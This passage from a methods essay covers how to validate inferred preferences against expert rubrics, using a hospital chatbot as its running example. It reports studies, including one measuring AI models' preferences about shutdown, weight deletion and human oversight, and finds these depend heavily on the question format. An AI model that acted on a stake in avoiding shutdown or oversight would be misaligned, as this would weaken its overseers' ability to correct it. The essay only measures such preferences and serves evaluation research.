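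A shared method can also mislead when the two measures look different. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own behavior, then had 151 people and a panel of three language models rate samples of that behavior. No model on the panel rated samples from its own developer's models. The questionnaire was highly reliable, but its average correlation with the people's ratings was 0.09. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), its correlation was 0.53 with the panel's ratings and 0.18 with the people's. A researcher who had used only AI judges would have thought the questionnaire measured responsiveness fairly well. The difference between the two correlations is only just statistically significant, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive,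 but it is still a good reason to include human raters whenever language models supply both measures.

### How much depends on the instrument

With more than two methods, researchers can estimate how much of a measured preference would survive a change of method. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, August 2026) made this estimate for the preferences of AI models. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether models have coherent preferences, but they had used different models, outcomes and questions. Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the type of question.

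Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. Hung used five instruments and repeated each measurement five times, for 11,400 scored responses in all:

- a choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of which outcome the model would choose
- an offer of points with an unpleasant outcome attached, described in numbers, to find where the model stops accepting
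- the same offer with the outcome described in words
- a request for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another

Hung then divided the variation in the scores among its sources. The part of a model's ranking of outcomes that was specific to that model and stable across instruments had a variance of 0.028, and the part that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.196. The instrument-dependent part was therefore 87.6 percent of their sum. In 200 simulated studies where the instruments all measured the same preferences, this share averaged 27.8 percent and never exceeded 44.2 percent.

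Similar instruments gave similar results. Choices and predicted choices had a correlation of 0.99, so Hung suggests treating them as one instrument, and the two kinds of points offer had a correlation of 0.86. But choices had a correlation of 0.01 with the points offers described in numbers and −0.29 with those described in words. An error in one instrument's wording could explain the negative correlation. The near-zero correlation isn't affected by that error, and it shows that adding only instruments of the same type would have been misleading.

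Hung's formula for reliability across instruments and repetitions gives 0.35 for the whole study and only 0.05 for a single instrument used once. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. Reliability for individual outcomes also differed widely from the average. It was 0.89 for human oversight, but for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, Hung could not detect any stable difference between models.

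The 87.6 percent describes only the differences between models. The five models in this part of the analysis ranked the outcomes similarly, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.95. When models barely differ, even small quirks of an instrument can account for most of the difference between them. Hung's figures allow the same calculation for the ranking the models share. About 62 percent of that ranking changed with the instrument, which is less extreme but still a serious problem.

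The analysis excluded the other three models because too many of their scores were missing. One of them, Claude, refused 18 percent of the questions and gave a trade-off rate of exactly zero every time. The result may therefore not hold for models that often decline to answer. It also doesn't show how much people's preferences depend on the instrument. The hospital could measure this by repeating the study with patients in place of the models and features of replies in place of the outcomes.

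### Checking against what people do later

Varying the instrument can't rule out an error that all the instruments share. For that, researchers need evidence from outside the study, such as what people do when the decision is their own. The 1971 job study by Huber, Daneshgar and Ford is a good model. It compared the weights job seekers stated, and the weights inferred from their ratings, with the jobs they later took. The stated weights gave the chosen job the top rank for 18 of 30 people, and the inferred weights did so for 9 of 30.

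With 30 people, chance could explain some of this difference. If the two sets of weights were equally good, a gap this large would occur between 0.4 and 9 percent of the time, depending on how often both succeeded with the same person. The success rates also need a baseline. If someone had only three jobs to choose from, a random ranking would put the right one first a third of the time.

John and Edwards list several other weaknesses. The analysis included only jobs the person had called acceptable, although the model might have ranked a rejected job highly. Most salaries were estimates. The model covered five features of a job, and people may have cared about others. Their preferences may also have changed during interviews, after the researchers had estimated the weights. A new study could fix much of this by recording which offers each person received, ranking only those offers, and asking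 for the weights again just before the decision.

The hospital would need an action that reflects what patients want. Whether patients take the correct dose shows whether they understood the reply, but they can understand it and still wish it were shorter. A better criterion might be whether they later switch the chatbot to a "brief answers" setting, because they will then get the shorter answers they chose. But many people never open a settings menu, so leaving the setting alone would be weak evidence that they like long answers.

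### When the two specifications disagree

The hospital can also learn a lot by examining the cases where the inferred weights and a physician's rubric disagree. Suppose it takes 200 patient questions, each with several draft answers. The weights and the rubric select the same answer for 150 questions and different answers for the other 50. A match score would be 75 percent and would count all 50 differences as errors in the inference.

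Instead, the hospital shows each of the 50 pairs to another physician, in random order and without revealing which specification selected which answer. The physicians prefer the inferred choice in 30 pairs, or 60 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.46 to 0.74

This result is strong evidence against treating the rubric as ground truth. If the rubric were always right and the reviewing physicians recognized the better answer 80 percent of the time, they would prefer the inferred choice in about 10 of the 50 pairs, and getting 30 would be practically impossible. But the result doesn't establish that the inferred weights are better. The interval includes 50 percent, and a fair coin would land heads at least 30 times in 50 about 10 percent of the time.

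The comparison leaves several questions open:

- Both specifications may have selected a bad answer in some of the 150 cases where they agreed. The hospital should have physicians compare a sample of those answers with the rejected drafts.
- Hiding the source doesn't hide the style. If the inferred weights tend to select longer answers and physicians are impressed by length, the 30 wins may reflect length alone.
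- The 20 losses may matter more than the 30 wins. One answer that leaves out an overdose warning could outweigh many small improvements in clarity.
- The reviewers were physicians, so the result says little about which answers patients would choose.

Repeat judgments would show how much to trust each verdict. If the same physicians saw the pairs again a month later and reversed half their choices, they were probably guessing, and the 60 percent figure would mean little. Verdicts from other physicians would help separate one reviewer's taste from a widely shared view.

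Testing whether the 50 pairs are typical requires new cases, not more verdicts on the same pairs. The table assumes that the result stays at 60 percent and that two physicians' verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.4.

| Evidence | Judgments | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs, one physician each | 50 | 46 to 74% |
| The same 50 pairs, five physicians each | 250 | 50 to 70% |
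| 200 pairs, one physician each | 200 | 53 to 67% |

New pairs narrow the interval more and require fewer judgments, although the hospital would need about 800 questions to find 200 disagreements. It should choose some of those questions deliberately, for example ones about other medicines or from worried parents. If it plans to use the weights for training, it also needs answers from a chatbot trained on those weights.

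The physicians' reasons can also show what the rubric is missing. If they preferred many of the inferred choices because those answers mentioned other medicines that contain acetaminophen, the rubric probably lacks an item about such medicines. The hospital could add one, but it would then need to test the revised rubric on new cases, because it wrote the new item to fit the old ones.

### What to report

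Readers can judge a match score only if researchers explain how they produced it. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that a little under half of the benchmarks came with no evidence or argument that they measured what they were claimed to measure.

There is no shortage of advice on what to report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 items of recommended practice from 52 studies, far more than most readers will check. For a match score, five facts matter most:

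- Who wrote the expert specification, and whose preferences they meant it to record.
- What they had seen beforehand, including the method's output, other rubrics and any draft by a language model.
- How well experts agreed when they wrote specifications separately, and how well each agreed with their own earlier answers.
- Which measure produced the score, on what cases, and what a simple baseline such as equal weights would have scored.
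- What the researchers intend the inferred specification for, and which uses they have not tested.

The hospital could write its validity case in four sentences. One physician wrote the rubric to record what patients need, before seeing any of the chatbot's answers. No other physician wrote one, so agreement between physicians is unknown. The inferred weights selected the same answer as the rubric on 150 of 200 questions, and equal weights did so on 140. The hospital plans to use the inferred weights to choose among drafts from its current chatbot and has not tested them for training.

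*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should also publish results for individual items. If the hospital released its 50 pairs, someone else could show them to patients. The hospital should keep some pairs private, since future models may train on whatever it publishes.

### Cost, regress and unstable preferences

The hospital can keep costs down because it doesn't need every test, and some of the best ones are quick. At three minutes per pair, comparing 50 pairs takes two and a half hours of physicians' time. Hung's results also show that researchers can often get higher reliability from the same number of questions. Doubling the number of repetitions from five to ten would raise reliability from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the number of instruments instead would raise it to 0.52. If the hospital can't afford the tests needed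 to use the weights for training, it can still use them for something less risky.

A more philosophical objection is the regress that Cronbach and Meehl described, in which every outside judge needs validating too. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, for example, 200 people used four methods to weight considerations for choosing a nuclear waste site. Two of the methods were consistent and agreed fairly well with each other, but their weights poorly matched those of managers at the US Department of Energy. The study counts this against the methods, though the participants and the managers may have wanted different things.

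Some tests avoid the regress because they don't need a judge. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) borrow such tests from economists who estimate the value of things nobody sells, such as clean rivers. They asked six language models to advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy at various tax levels. Nobody knows the right price, but a sensible adviser should support the policy less as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the household's income was $75,000. When asked for the most the household should pay, it gave typical answers between $575 and $1,650, even for a household with a higher income.

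The hospital could likewise check that adding a missing overdose warning never lowers an answer's score. A failure would reveal an error whichever expert is right. A pass is less informative, as Alexander and Kling emphasize. The two newest models passed every test of this kind that could be scored, yet the values implied by their advice were about four and six times those of people who took the original survey. Similarly, weights that greatly undervalue safety would still reward an extra warning.

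Beyond such tests, the hospital has to rely on patients' choices, blind reviews by physicians and later behavior. Each can be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Campbell and Fiske accept that independence between methods is a matter of degree and that researchers can usually hope only for evidence of relative validity. Such evidence is enough for many decisions. For example, the hospital doesn't have to settle whether the weight for safety is 0.3 or 0.35 if both values select the same replies.

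The last objection is that testing theory was built for stable traits, and preferences may not be traits. Ghafouri and colleagues give good reasons to take this seriously, since people may construct a preference on the spot or answer without having one. They also note that the pattern of survey answers can change dramatically when people can choose "don't know".

But the tests can measure stability, and it can differ from one preference to another, as it did for Hung's outcomes. If patients consistently favor safety but their taste for brevity changes with the wording of the question, the hospital can report the preference for safety and drop the one for brevity. Campbell and Fiske also point out that what counts as trait and what counts as method depends on the purpose. Suppose patients prefer short replies only when they see two side by side. That would be misleading as a description of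 what they want in general, but it is what the hospital needs to know if the chatbot will always show two drafts and let the patient pick one.
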